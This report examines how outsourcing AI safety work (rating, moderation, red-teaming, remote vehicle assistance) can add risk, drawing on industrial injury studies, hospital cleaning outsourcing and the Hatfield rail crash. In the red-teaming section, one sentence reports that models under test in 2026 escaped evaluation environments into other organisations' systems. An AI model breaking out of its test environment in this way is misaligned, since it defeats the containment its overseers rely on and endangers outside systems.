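# Contract and outsourced workers in AI safety processes: risks, industrial evidence and management practice

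## Who does outsourced AI safety work, and how industry measures contractor safety

Companies that build AI models, called *developers* here, outsource much of the work that keeps those models safe. Outside firms and self-employed people label training data, rate the model's answers, remove harmful material, probe the model for weaknesses and, for some products, help run the system once it is in use. A *vendor* is a firm that supplies workers, data, testing or operations to the developer under contract. A *contracted worker* is anyone who does the developer's work without being its employee, and a *direct employee* is someone on the developer's payroll.

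Refineries, mines and building sites relied on contractors long before AI developers did, and researchers have studied for decades whether contractors there are injured more often than employees, and why. Their findings are the closest available evidence on how to manage contracted AI work. Readers need to know who does the AI work and what the industrial safety figures measure before they can apply these findings.

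### Four kinds of outsourced work

*Data workers* label and rate material to produce the examples from which a model learns. They might draw a box around a pedestrian in a photograph or score a chatbot's reply. *Microwork in Egypt* (2026) defines their work as repetitive online tasks, split into standard units and paid by the piece, the hour or the project. Lawyers, doctors and other professionals now do a harder version of this work. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) explains that some contractors write scoring guides ("rubrics" or "evals") that developers use both to teach a model and to grade its answers. A safety failure in this work is a bad judgement that the model then learns, as when a rater marks dangerous medical advice as helpful or a rubric omits a necessary warning. Users bear the harm, perhaps months later, and it is hard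 to trace back to one rater. If the developer trains and grades with the same rubric, grading will not reveal the mistake, because the bad answer earns full marks.

Moderators decide whether a post, image or conversation breaks the rules. They can fail by leaving up something harmful or taking down something legitimate. Du and Okolo (2025) report in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* that Facebook hired only a few moderators for millions of users' content in Afghanistan and removed less than 1% of hate speech there. That failure harms the people the hate speech targets. Moderators are also harmed, because their job is to look at violence and abuse. Du and Okolo cite a survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya that recorded 60 separate incidents of psychological harm, including panic attacks and post-traumatic stress disorder.

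*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. Capability testing asks what a model can do, such as whether it could carry out a cyberattack. Some of this work is expert and some is routine. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, for example, describes data workers who check that chatbots give no instructions for violence or self-harm. The usual failure is that testers overlook a weakness, the developer releases the model because the tests found nothing, and users or other people are harmed. A test can also cause harm directly. Testers run models in an *evaluation environment*, a computer set-up that, when the test requires it, is supposed to have no route to real systems. In 2026, models under test got out of such environments and into other organisations' systems.

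The last kind of work is operations, the day-to-day human help that a finished AI system needs. Self-driving vehicles are the clearest case. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven American companies his staff questioned in early 2026 use remote assistants, people who advise a vehicle from a distance when it meets something confusing. None would disclose how often this happens, though all said that the vehicle would ignore dangerous advice.

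An incident in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on that assurance. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash. The account does not say who employed the agent, so the case shows how remote assistance can fail but not whether contracting played a part. The car's software may also have been a weak point. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a continuing federal inquiry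 into whether Waymo's software update fixed a defect that let its cars pass school buses after first slowing or stopping.

### Forms of employment

A vendor employee works for an outsourcing firm, usually in an office with team leaders and on a short contract. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), written by the Aapti Institute for the German development agency GIZ, describes Kenyan contracts that expire just before the worker would qualify for regular benefits. An agency worker is on a staffing agency's payroll but takes daily instructions from managers at the developer or the vendor.

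Platform workers are self-employed and take tasks from websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Silva notes that they are paid for a task only if the client approves the result. According to GIZ, most get no training in the quality standards that AI work requires. Specialist testing firms, by contrast, choose their own people and methods and sell findings, such as red-team reports or capability scores.

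Suppliers do not fit neatly into these categories. Silva lists Mercor, a San Francisco Bay Area start-up, as a per-task or per-project platform. Mercor also sells model evaluation to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the contractors who do the work, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. A developer that buys an expert evaluation may therefore be relying on the judgement of self-employed people it has never met.

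Developers also differ in whether they use contractors for the same job. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its remote assistants are all its own employees in Texas and Pennsylvania. Waymo wrote to the senator that it has about 70 remote agents on duty at any moment and that roughly half are in the Philippines, where vendors oversee them under Waymo's direct supervision. Waymo reserves collisions and other complex events for a team in the United States. Whether a worker is an employee or a contractor matters for safety because it determines who trains the worker, who can correct a mistake and whom the worker can tell about a problem.

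### One task, followed down the chain

Suppose a developer wants people to judge its chatbot's conversations. Its researchers know which model the ratings will train, who uses it and which bad answers have turned up before. They write guidelines and send them to a vendor. The vendor sets a rate of pay, a deadline and an accuracy target, and may subcontract the recruiting or part of the work to another firm. The person who rates the conversations sees only a guideline, a conversation and a scoring form. That person does not receive anything the researchers knew but did not write down, or anything the vendor cut to make the project run faster.

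凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature about people who train AI, follows one worker through such a chain. Katya (a pseudonym), an out-of-work writer, came to Mercor through a link in a copywriting job advert from a firm called Crossing Hurdles. Her first project there was to write questions that users might ask, ideal answers to them and detailed criteria for judging an answer. Other reviewers then checked her work. Nobody told her whose model it was or what the project was for; the managers spoke only of "the client". The project stopped after two days. Mercor offered her a contract for the next one by email on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later.

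That second job was to rate a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The criteria included whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone. If one of those users had sounded like a child in trouble, Katya would have had to decide whether it was her job to report it, find a supervisor, and trust the supervisor to pass the warning to a client whose name she did not know.

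Like her, other outsourced workers have not known who their client was. Participants in GIZ's African consultation reported that workers do not learn what the data is for, how the client will use it or what risks it carries, and that layers of subcontracting make it hard to tell who is responsible for pay, complaints or mental health. Du and Okolo report that people in Kenya labelling data for a platform called Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, a large American data company. Ahmad (2026) argues in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* that subcontracting keeps workers from knowing which global firm they serve, and that non-disclosure agreements enforce the secrecy.

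Workers have more difficulty getting warnings to the developer than the developer has getting instructions to them. At a data-labelling vendor, a worker's concern may have to go through team leaders, quality auditors and client-facing supervisors before it reaches the developer, and GIZ found that many concerns do not get past these intermediaries.

A developer can still communicate directly with workers at the end of a long chain of contracts. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a worker at Sama, an outsourcing firm that trained Meta's AI systems from Nairobi. She did nearly all her work in Meta's own software, which logged her productivity and bathroom breaks. She said Meta emptied the work queues around midnight on the day a Swedish newspaper exposed how Meta's smart glasses handled private footage. A developer with that much access could put a warning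 on every worker's screen, and could presumably give every worker a button for sending warnings to the developer.

All of this evidence comes from interviews and consultations, mostly about working conditions. It is good evidence that workers lack information, but none of these accounts measured how many wrong labels or missed dangers this caused.

### How many workers, and how many intermediaries

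There is no reliable count of the people who do this work. The most widely circulated figure comes from the World Bank. *Working Without Borders* (Datta, Rong and colleagues, 2023) estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work. The lower number is based on web scraping and website traffic and excludes China, while the upper one is based on a survey in 17 countries. Both cover all online gig work, not just data work, and include marginal workers, defined in the report's slides as people who work under ten hours a week and earn less than a quarter of their income this way. Du and Okolo give almost the same range as a count of "data laborers", which overstates the data workforce by an unknown and probably large factor.

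Company figures are narrower but measure different things. Mercor says around 30,000 professionals work for it each week. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates, according to beSpacific, a blog that excerpts the English version of the feature about Katya. Amazon advertises over 500,000 contractors on Mechanical Turk. The two larger figures describe pools that a client could draw on rather than people at work in a given week. The figures should not be added together, because one person can register with several platforms. None of them separates safety work from other data work.

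Intermediaries are easier to count. Silva, of the Dutch research centre SOMO, used press reports, union statements and company publications to identify at least 30 firms supplying human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each, so the big buyers share many suppliers. The true number is probably higher, because Silva could count only publicly known relationships. A business database listed almost 500 companies in the whole AI data collection and labelling sector.

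### What industry measures

The standard measure in American workplaces is the injury rate per 100 full-time workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{N}{EH} \times 200{,}000$$

Here *N* is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses in a year, and *EH* is the total hours all employees worked that year. The 200,000 represents 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. In a worked example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a company with 11 cases in 130,000 hours has a rate of 16.9. The average for US private industry in 2025 was 2.3.

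Dividing by hours lets an investigator compare a small contractor with the large company that hired it, which industrial studies call the host or client. Small contractors' rates are still unstable. The company in the example has the equivalent of 65 full-time workers, so one extra injury would raise its rate by about 1.5. At the national average rate, it would be expected to record one or two cases a year. If cases arise independently, it would have roughly a one-in-five chance of recording none, so a year without recorded cases is weak evidence that a firm of that size is safe. The injury count also depends on what employers write in their logs. *Under-reporting* is the share of real incidents or concerns that never enters the official record.

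A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, like the Waymo car's pass by the school bus in Austin. Near misses are more common than injuries, so they are useful as early warnings, but they are recorded only if someone notices and reports them. In Austin, the bus had cameras and the school district reported the violations, but there is no such footage when a rater approves a dangerous answer.

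*Safety climate* is the workers' shared view of how much safety counts when it conflicts with output. Researchers measure it with surveys that ask workers how far they agree with statements about, for example, whether their supervisor would stop a job over a hazard when the work is already late. They then average the answers within a team. The result describes what workers expect to happen to them if they put safety first, which matters as much for someone labelling data against a timer as for someone on a scaffold.

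The comparison between industry and AI safety work has a large weakness, because most industrial studies count injuries to the workers themselves, while failed AI safety work mostly hurts users and third parties. The wrong answer endangered the children in Austin but not the remote agent in Michigan. A vendor could report no injuries for years while its staff repeatedly approved harmful answers. Workers' motives also differ, because a scaffolder who skips a check may fall, whereas a rater who skips one will probably never learn the result.

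Injury figures cannot show how much risk outsourcing adds to AI work, with the partial exception of moderation, which injures the people who do it. A few industrial studies have also tracked harm to outsiders, but the industrial research is more useful for explaining why contractors get hurt, because a worker who lacks information or does not know whom to warn can endanger other people in the same way.

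## Estimating how much risk contracting adds

Contracted workers could get hurt more often than employees even if contracting itself did no harm. A factory might use them for its most dangerous jobs, or they might be younger and newer to the site. Attributing the injuries to contracting when they are caused by something that goes along with it is a problem called *confounding*. A fair estimate has to compare contracted workers with direct employees who do the same work in similar conditions.

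Researchers usually report the result as a *rate ratio*, which is the contracted workers' injury rate divided by the employees' rate. A ratio of 2 means contracted workers get hurt twice as often for the same hours of work. Most of the evidence concerns temporary agency workers, because some American states keep insurance records that identify them.

### Injury rates among temporary workers

Quinlan, Mayhew and Bohle (2001), in *The global expansion of precarious employment*, reviewed 93 publications since 1984 on insecure work in industrialised countries. In 76 of them, insecure work was associated with worse safety, measured by injuries, disease, exposure to hazards or knowledge of safety rules. The pattern was strongest for outsourcing, where well over 90% of more than 25 studies found this association. Among studies of temporary workers, 14 of 24 found it. A handful of studies of part-time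 workers found no clear link, and some found that part-timers did better.

These counts show the direction of the effect but not its size. They give a small interview study the same weight as an analysis of a whole state's insurance claims. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a study that finds no effect.

Measuring how much risk contracting adds requires reliable counts of injuries and hours worked, and temporary work makes both difficult. In the United States, employers are often confused about whether the agency or the host company should record a temporary worker's injury. As a result, according to *A staffing perspective on barriers to and facilitators of temporary worker safety*, the national injury survey does not capture these injuries accurately. *Health Equity and Worker Justice in Temporary Staffing* gives a rate of about one litigated claim per 100 temporary workers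 in Illinois, but that rate is based on a snapshot of the workforce rather than hours worked, and many more people pass through agencies in a year. Calculating an AI data platform's error rate from registered workers, rather than from hours or completed tasks, would have the same flaw.

Washington State has better records because employers there report hours worked when paying for workers' compensation insurance. *Temporary workers in Washington state* (Smith, Silverstein, Bonauto and colleagues, 2010) analysed 342,540 accepted claims for injuries between January 2003 and June 2006, comparing agency workers with workers in standard jobs in the same industry. Agency workers had higher rates for every type of injury, and about twice the rate in construction and manufacturing. Their rate of injuries from being caught in or struck by something was 4.93 times that of standard workers in construction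 and 4.05 times in manufacturing.

The agency workers also stayed off work longer, with a median of 40 days against 27. Their injuries were not necessarily worse, since their medical costs were lower and an agency worker may have no job to go back to.

Matching by industry is crude, because a construction firm employs both roofers and bookkeepers. Foley (2017), in *Factors underlying observed injury rate differences between temporary workers and permanent peers*, made a closer comparison using claims from 2011 to 2015. Washington's insurance scheme sorts work into risk classes by hazard and reserves 16 of them for agency workers. Foley matched these with the classes of permanent workers in the most similar occupations. Agency workers filed claims for lost working days at 1.44 times the permanent workers' rate. Adjusting for the different mix of classes raised the ratio to 2.01 (95% confidence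 interval 1.85 to 2.16).

That average covers ratios from 5.25 in agriculture to 0.82 in warehousing. *Temporary Worker Injury Claims* (2023), from the state's research programme, SHARP, reports a lower adjusted ratio of 1.66 for 2016 to 2021, because temporary workers' claim rates had fallen faster than those of permanent workers. Since the ratio can fall by that much within a few years, the extra risk of using agency workers is not fixed.

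Evidence from elsewhere is consistent with this. *Injury Among Temporary and Permanent Workers in Ohio* (Wurzelbacher, Al‐Tarawneh and Bertke, 2020) describes an analysis of over 1.3 million claims from 2001 to 2013, in which agency workers had higher injury rates than permanent workers in comparable jobs. An overview by the Upjohn Institute, an American employment research centre, describes a comparison inside one midwestern factory, where temporary workers got hurt two to three times as often as permanent workers on similar tasks. Comparing workers within one factory removes differences between workplaces, but a single factory may be unusual.

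Like the warehouse workers, agency staff in office services did no worse than permanent staff in Foley's figures, and office work is the category that most resembles data labelling. Foley also cites four surveys that found no difference in health, including Saloniemi and Salminen's 2010 study of fixed-term workers. These surveys covered fixed-term, contingent or "atypical" employees, a wider group than agency workers, so they do not directly contradict the insurance records, but they suggest that some forms of temporary contract are not harmful.

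### Whether contractors get the more dangerous jobs

The main objection to all these figures is that companies give contractors the more dangerous tasks. A made-up example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that routine tasks injure 1 worker per 100 each year and hazardous tasks injure 5 per 100. Employees spend 20% of their time on hazardous tasks and contractors spend 80%. If contract status has no effect at all, the expected rates per 100 workers are:

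$$\text{employees: } 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 5 = 1.8$$

$$\text{contractors: } 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 5 = 4.2$$

Differences in tasks alone make the contractors' rate 2.3 times the employees' rate. Now suppose the contractors' observed rate is 6.3. The raw ratio is 6.3 / 1.8, or 3.5. Employees would have had a rate of 4.2 on the same tasks, so the fair comparison is 6.3 / 4.2, or 1.5. Contract status might explain the remaining difference, but so might age, inexperience or anything else that differs between the two groups.

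A developer can make the same calculation for rating mistakes. If it sends most of its ambiguous conversations to a vendor and keeps the easy ones, the vendor will make more mistakes even if its raters are just as good. The developer first needs to know how often its own staff misrate ambiguous conversations.

In Washington, adjusting for job mix raised the ratio from 1.44 to 2.01, which counts against the objection. Agency workers must have worked a disproportionate share of their hours in classes where they file fewer claims, so the raw ratio understated the difference.

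Two people in the same class could still do different tasks. Foley examined this in telephone interviews with 194 injured agency workers and 266 injured permanent workers about ten kinds of hazard. After adjustment for factors such as industry, age and time in the job, the agency workers' odds of reporting a higher level of exposure to fall hazards were about half those of the permanent workers. They also reported less exposure to dust, crowding and biological hazards. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other six hazards.

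The comparison is harder to interpret because Foley interviewed only injured workers, but it still has some value. In the made-up example, hazardous tasks cause 95% of the contractors' injuries and 56% of the employees'. If contract status also multiplied the risk of every task equally, those percentages would stay the same. A large difference in tasks should therefore show up among injured workers, and Foley did not find one.

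Another weakness of the interviews is that only 39% of the selected agency workers and 30% of the permanent workers took part. Foley also warns that newcomers may not recognise hazards and so may under-report them. In Australia, however, agency workers doing outdoor council work told Underhill and Quinlan (2011), in *How Precarious Employment Affects Health and Safety at Work*, that the council's own employees left them the worst jobs, such as walking over piles of rubbish and mowing steep ground. Task mix probably explains little of the difference in Washington, but it could explain a lot at a particular company, which is a good reason for a company to record who does what.

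Inexperience is a more serious rival explanation. Foley cites a Canadian study in which workers in their first month with an employer were four times as likely to have a lost-time claim as those who had been there over a year. In Washington, 47% of the injured agency workers had been in the job for less than 30 days, compared with 37% of the injured permanent workers. The ratio of 2.01 does not adjust for time in the job, age or sex, so some of it reflects that agency workers are more often new.

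A company that could keep the same contracted workers for years should subtract the risk that comes from workers being new. If it is instead estimating the effect of replacing employees with a changing series of agency workers, it should leave that risk in, because some of those workers will always be new.

Some of the difference seems to come from the agency arrangement and not just from short jobs. Hopkins (2017) used observation and other qualitative methods to compare agency workers with directly hired temporary workers. The agency workers had worse safety experiences, including inadequate training, poor protective equipment and confusion about who supervised them. Hopkins did not measure injury rates. The equipment problem may be local, since Foley found no shortage of protective equipment among agency workers in Washington.

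False claims could also inflate the ratio. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Workers' Compensation Claims by Temporary Help Services Workers and Traditional Employees Paper* (2017), economic theory predicts that agency workers will file more spurious claims, because agencies know less about safety conditions at the workplace than a direct employer would. Foley reasoned that false claims should cluster in injuries that are hard to verify, such as back strain, but strains and similar disorders made up a slightly smaller share of agency workers' claims than of permanent workers' claims. The large ratios that Smith and colleagues found for workers caught in or struck by objects also count against fraud, since injuries such as a crushed hand are hard to fake. Under-reporting could lower the ratio if agency workers are more afraid to claim than permanent workers.

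### Three ways contracting can cause harm

Underhill and Quinlan studied why agency workers get hurt more often than direct employees. In the Australian state of Victoria, they read insurers' investigation files on 198 injured agency workers and 198 injured direct employees from the same occupations and years. They also held five focus groups, with 29 agency workers and nine union officials in total. They organised their findings using an earlier model by Quinlan and Bohle, which attributes the extra risk to economic pressure, disorganisation and regulatory failure.

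*Economic pressure* starts with casual contracts. Most of the injured agency workers had them, and were paid only for the hours they worked at a host company. If a worker complains, slows down or takes time off, the agency may say it has no more placements. These workers therefore accept a pace or a task that a secure employee might refuse, and carry on with a minor injury until it becomes serious. One man, who had to build a wooden pallet every 30 seconds beside a bigger and more practised colleague, was hurt within two days.

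The workers had reason to be afraid, since 46% of the injured casual agency workers got no further placements after claiming compensation. The equivalent figure for casual workers hired directly was 14%. Both groups had insecure contracts, so the agency arrangement seems to have made it easier to drop workers who claimed. Data workers whose pay depends on the client's approval of each task face similar pressure, which studies of piece rates examine more directly.

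*Disorganisation* arises between the two firms because the agency knows the worker and the host knows the job. An agency in a hurry to fill a place may send someone unsuitable. In one case, a car mechanic crushed several fingers while repairing a tractor on his first day in a council workshop. The host may then skip basic safety training because it assumes the agency has provided it. When the worker reports a hazard, each firm can say the other is responsible, which a warehouse worker in one focus group compared to a "ping-pong ball".

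Safety routines designed for permanent staff can also fail when outsiders use them. One company expected each forklift driver to keep his own vehicle clean. That worked for employees, who drove the same forklift every day, but agency drivers switched between vehicles. One of them slipped on a greasy step, although nobody had broken an obvious rule.

The timing of injuries fits this explanation. Among injured agency workers, 35% were hurt within a month of starting a placement, compared with 5% of injured direct employees in their first month of employment. Katya, the writer who rated a chatbot's conversations for an unnamed client, faced the same kind of boundary.

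*Regulatory failure* means that safety law protects contracted workers less well in practice than on paper. In Victoria, the agency and the host both have a legal duty to keep the worker safe, but each can wait for the other to act. Casual workers seldom insist on their rights when they can lose their placement for doing so. A small agency facing prosecution can close and reopen under another name, which makes enforcement harder for inspectors. Regulators with limited budgets also prefer to prosecute large, stable firms, so the agencies most likely to ignore the law are the least likely to be prosecuted. Liability can even encourage a host to do less, as in the US petrochemical plants described by the Upjohn Institute, where it led managers to leave training to contractors.

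AI work often crosses borders as well. When a vendor in the Philippines oversees remote agents who give guidance to self-driving cars in the United States, an inspector in either country sees only part of the operation.

Underhill and Quinlan's evidence shows that these things happen but not how often. Insurers investigated only some claims, and rarely those for obvious injuries such as fractures. The focus groups were mostly union members who disliked agency work. The three categories are also so broad that almost any problem would fit one of them, which makes the model useful as a checklist but hard to prove wrong.

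Foley's interviews provide a partial test, and they support disorganisation better than economic pressure. Only 43% of the injured agency workers said the host had checked their experience with the task, while 65% of permanent workers said their employer had. Three-quarters of the agency workers had received no safety training from the host or had received it only at the start, compared with 45% of permanent workers. But agency workers were no more likely than permanent workers to say they finished their shifts exhausted, which we would expect if employers were driving them harder. They were also about as likely to say safety was important to their managers. A company that acted on these findings would start by checking experience and repeating training.

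Poor coordination between companies can also contribute to disasters that hurt many people at once. Companies had problems communicating with each other in the Hatfield rail crash of 2000, the Montara oil spill of 2009 and the Deepwater Horizon accident of 2010. These cases illustrate how contracting can add risk, but nobody knows how many similar operations with several contractors ran safely, so we can't use them to estimate how much contracting raises the risk.

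### Hospital cleaning, where patients bear the harm

Hospital cleaning is closer to AI safety work than the jobs in the injury studies are, because the harm from mistakes falls mainly on other people. A cleaner who misses a contaminated drip stand will probably stay well, but a patient may catch an infection days later. As with a rater's mistake, it would be hard to trace the harm back to one person. Cleaning also looks like a support job that a hospital can safely outsource, and a developer might think of data labelling the same way.

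Litwin, Avgar and Becker (2017), in *Superbugs Versus Outsourced Cleaners*, studied infections with *Clostridium difficile* at 297 general hospitals in California in 2012. This bacterium causes severe diarrhoea and can kill. Its spores survive on floors and sheets and resist alcohol hand gel, but the right bleach solution destroys them, so infections depend heavily on cleaning. To exclude people who had arrived with the infection, they counted only positive samples from a patient's fourth day in hospital onwards. The counts came from laboratory tests, so cleaners' fear of reporting mistakes could not have distorted them.

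The researchers measured outsourcing as the share of a hospital's cleaning budget spent on purchased services. They adjusted for the total cleaning budget, the number of beds, how ill the patients were, and whether the hospital was for-profit, urban or academic. Their model predicted about 17 cases a year at a typical hospital that outsourced no cleaning and about 36 at one that spent half its cleaning budget on purchased services. The predicted chance of having at least one case rose from 73% to 91%.

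The jump from 17 to 36, roughly a doubling, makes the effect look larger than it would be for most hospitals. The model uses the logarithm of the outsourced share, so most of the predicted rise happens at shares very close to zero. Its coefficient of 0.09 means that a tenfold increase in the share goes with about 23% more infections. Litwin and colleagues checked their measure with a sample of hospitals. Those with entirely in-house cleaners had shares of 0.01 to 0.22, because they still bought some services, while fully outsourced hospitals had shares of 0.85 to 0.97. The coefficient implies roughly 13% to 50% more infections in the second group than in the first.

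Litwin and colleagues tested for confounding, since badly run hospitals might both outsource more and have more infections. If that explained the link, outsourced cleaning should also predict other signs of poor care, but it did not predict readmissions among heart attack patients or patient satisfaction. They repeated the analysis with outsourced security guards, who have no obvious connection with infections, and found no link. When they included both kinds of outsourcing in one model, only outsourced cleaning predicted infections.

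These checks make general mismanagement an unlikely explanation, but they cannot rule out that some hospitals neglect hygiene in particular and therefore hire the cheapest cleaning firms. The data cover a single year, so the researchers could not see what happened when a hospital changed its arrangements. They also could not separate the effect of outsourcing itself from the effects of the low pay, high turnover and poor training that often accompany it, which might do as much harm among a hospital's own cleaners.

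Toffolutti and colleagues (2017) studied 126 acute hospital trusts in England, the public bodies that run hospitals, using data from 2010 to 2014. The University of Oxford reports that 51 of the trusts outsourced their cleaning and 75 used their own staff. The outsourcing trusts had more infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, and slightly lower ratings for cleanliness. Because the study compares different trusts, lasting differences between the two groups that the researchers did not measure could account for part of the result. The researchers also had no data on staff turnover or recruitment, so they could not test why outsourced cleaning might be worse.

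Elkomy, Cookson and Jones (2019), in *Cheap and Dirty*, dealt with lasting differences between trusts more directly. They used repeated observations of English trusts and controlled for each trust's lasting characteristics and for events that affected all trusts in a given period. If a trust always had high infection rates because of an old building or a poor neighbourhood, those rates would not be attributed to its cleaning contractor. Contracted cleaning was still cheaper and dirtier than in-house cleaning, and it was associated with more hospital infections. Other changes that happen at the same time as outsourcing could still distort the results. For example, a trust that runs short of money might contract out its cleaning and cut its nursing staff in the same year, and the effect of the staff cuts could then be attributed to the contracting.

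The two English studies drew on the same hospital system, so they are not fully independent. MRSA is also a less precise test of cleaning than *C. difficile*, which Litwin and colleagues describe as the hospital infection most closely tied to cleanliness. Still, the California and English studies together are better evidence than any one of them alone, because they used different bacteria, health systems and statistical methods, and all found more infections where outside firms did the cleaning.

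Elkomy and colleagues explain their result with an economic theory called *quality shading*. A contractor paid a fixed price keeps whatever it saves. If the client cannot define good work in advance or measure it afterwards, the contractor can save money by doing worse work, and the client may not notice.

The theory gives some reason to expect a larger problem in AI work. A hospital can specify which disinfectant to use, and laboratory tests will eventually detect infections caused by bad cleaning. An AI developer often cannot define a good answer as exactly, and no routine test counts the people harmed by bad answers. Elkomy and colleagues advise public managers to judge contractors partly by the quality of the core service, so a hospital would consider patients' health as well as clean floors. A developer following this advice would track how often its released model gives dangerous answers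 in the areas a vendor's raters covered, in addition to checking whether the raters met their accuracy target.

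## Deciding what to contract out and choosing a vendor

A developer can avoid some of the risk of contracting by keeping in-house the tasks on which a vendor could profit from careless work, and by choosing vendors carefully for the rest. There is little direct evidence from AI on either decision, but economists have worked out when a contractor gains by letting quality fall, and safety researchers have tested whether clients can identify a dangerous contractor in advance.

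### How a vendor profits from what the contract omits

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private firm. The choice matters because a buyer cannot describe good work completely in a contract or prove every lapse in court. If it could do both, it could demand the same work from an employee or a contractor. When something comes up that the contract does not cover, whoever controls the operation decides what to do, which is the buyer if the work is in-house and the contractor if it is not.

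In their model, the person running the service can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by an amount worth *b(e)* to the buyer. Improvements are worth *β(i)*, after subtracting what they cost to introduce. Neither kind of change breaks the contract. The two sides together do best if the provider maximises:

$$c(e) - b(e) + \beta(i) - e - i$$

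A contractor can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps all the savings. It gets paid for an improvement only if the buyer agrees to a new price, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides then split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises:

$$c(e) + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(i) - e - i$$

The damage *b(e)* has dropped out, so the contractor cuts costs too far. An employee needs the employer's approval for either kind of change and so has to take the damage into account, but receives at most half of the gain:

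$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left[c(e) - b(e) + \beta(i)\right] - e - i$$

Here *λ* ranges from 0, for an employee the employer could easily replace, to 1, for one it could not replace at all. Employees have weak incentives to cut costs or make improvements, so they do too little of both.

Suppose a vendor rates chatbot conversations for a fixed price each and finds that it can save 50 cents per conversation if its raters skim instead of reading. Skimming is worthwhile overall if the lost accuracy costs the developer 20 cents, but not if it costs $2, and the vendor gains 50 cents either way. An in-house team leader with the same idea would have to ask a manager, who would refuse if the loss were $2. If someone instead invents a better way to rate that is worth $1 per conversation, a vendor could bargain for 50 cents of that. An employee with a *λ* of 0.5 would get 25 cents, and so has less reason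 to look for improvements.

In the model, contractors are always cheaper but may do better or worse work. Keeping work in-house is better when cost-cutting does almost as much damage as it saves, and either improvements matter little or employees have nearly as much reason as a contractor to make them. Contracting is better when cost-cutting does little damage, as in rubbish collection. It can also be better when the buyer can test the product, as with weapons, where the government can set performance requirements and new designs are valuable.

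Several of Hart and colleagues' assumptions are too optimistic for AI safety work. They assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings, although they acknowledge that it might when a prison fails to train its guards. They also assume that the buyer can see the quality of the work, even if it could not prove a lapse in court. A developer that receives 100,000 ratings often cannot tell which ones are careless. Employees can hide careless work too, but a salaried employee does not keep the savings.

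Their basic model also has a buyer who acts in the public interest, but a developer bears only part of the harm that a bad answer does to users. Bringing work in-house therefore removes the vendor's incentive to skimp but not the developer's own.

Hart and colleagues applied the model to American prisons. Private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper, mostly because they paid guards less. Contracts could set standards for food and health care, but they were vague about when guards could use force and how good the guards had to be. In a comparison of three Tennessee prisons over 15 months, the private one reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while the two public ones reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators thought differences in reporting might explain some of the gap, and three prisons are too few for a firm conclusion.

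A detention centre in New Jersey shows the mechanism more clearly. Its operator, ESMOR, won the contract by bidding well below a competitor, partly by assuming lower wages. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, and ESMOR met those terms while hiring people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. It broke the contract's training requirements and told guards not to share information with the government officials who worked on the premises. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. A better-drafted contract would have helped only a little, because the government had not enforced the existing terms.

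### British rail maintenance

A client that contracts out work can also lose the knowledge it needs to check that work, as happened on Britain's railways. In the 1990s the government broke up the state-owned British Rail and gave the track to Railtrack, which contracted out track maintenance in 1995. The journalist Hope described the results in a 2004 interview with Iain Coucher, deputy chief executive of Railtrack's successor, Network Rail. British Rail's maintenance systems and most of its engineering records had gone to the contractors. Railtrack kept few engineers because it expected the contractors to make most of the decisions, monitor their own work and meet broad targets such as minutes of train delay.

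Railtrack assumed that private firms could cut costs by 30%, so it wrote falling prices into the contracts. By 1997 or 1998 the contractors were losing money, and by 1999 they had cut the workforce from about 18,000 to 12,000. The contracts also left out the heavy maintenance that extends the life of old track. When a contractor insisted that a stretch of track was too old to maintain and should be replaced, Railtrack's staff would insist that the contractor could still maintain it, even though they didn't know what condition the track was in.

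When the contracts came up for renewal around 1999 and 2000, the contractors raised their prices. In many places Railtrack switched to paying the contractors' costs plus a margin, and itself took on the risk of penalties for delays. A contractor paid this way has less reason to skimp, but Coucher said the contractors also no longer had an incentive to do the maintenance. Train performance fell in the summer of 2000.

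On October 17, 2000, a train from London to Leeds derailed near Hatfield at 185 km/h when a rail full of fatigue cracks broke. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* summarises the official findings that the contractor, Balfour Beatty, had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and that its client, Railtrack, had failed to manage Balfour Beatty. One Railtrack manager, whose job description required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety." Another could not follow technical discussions about track work.

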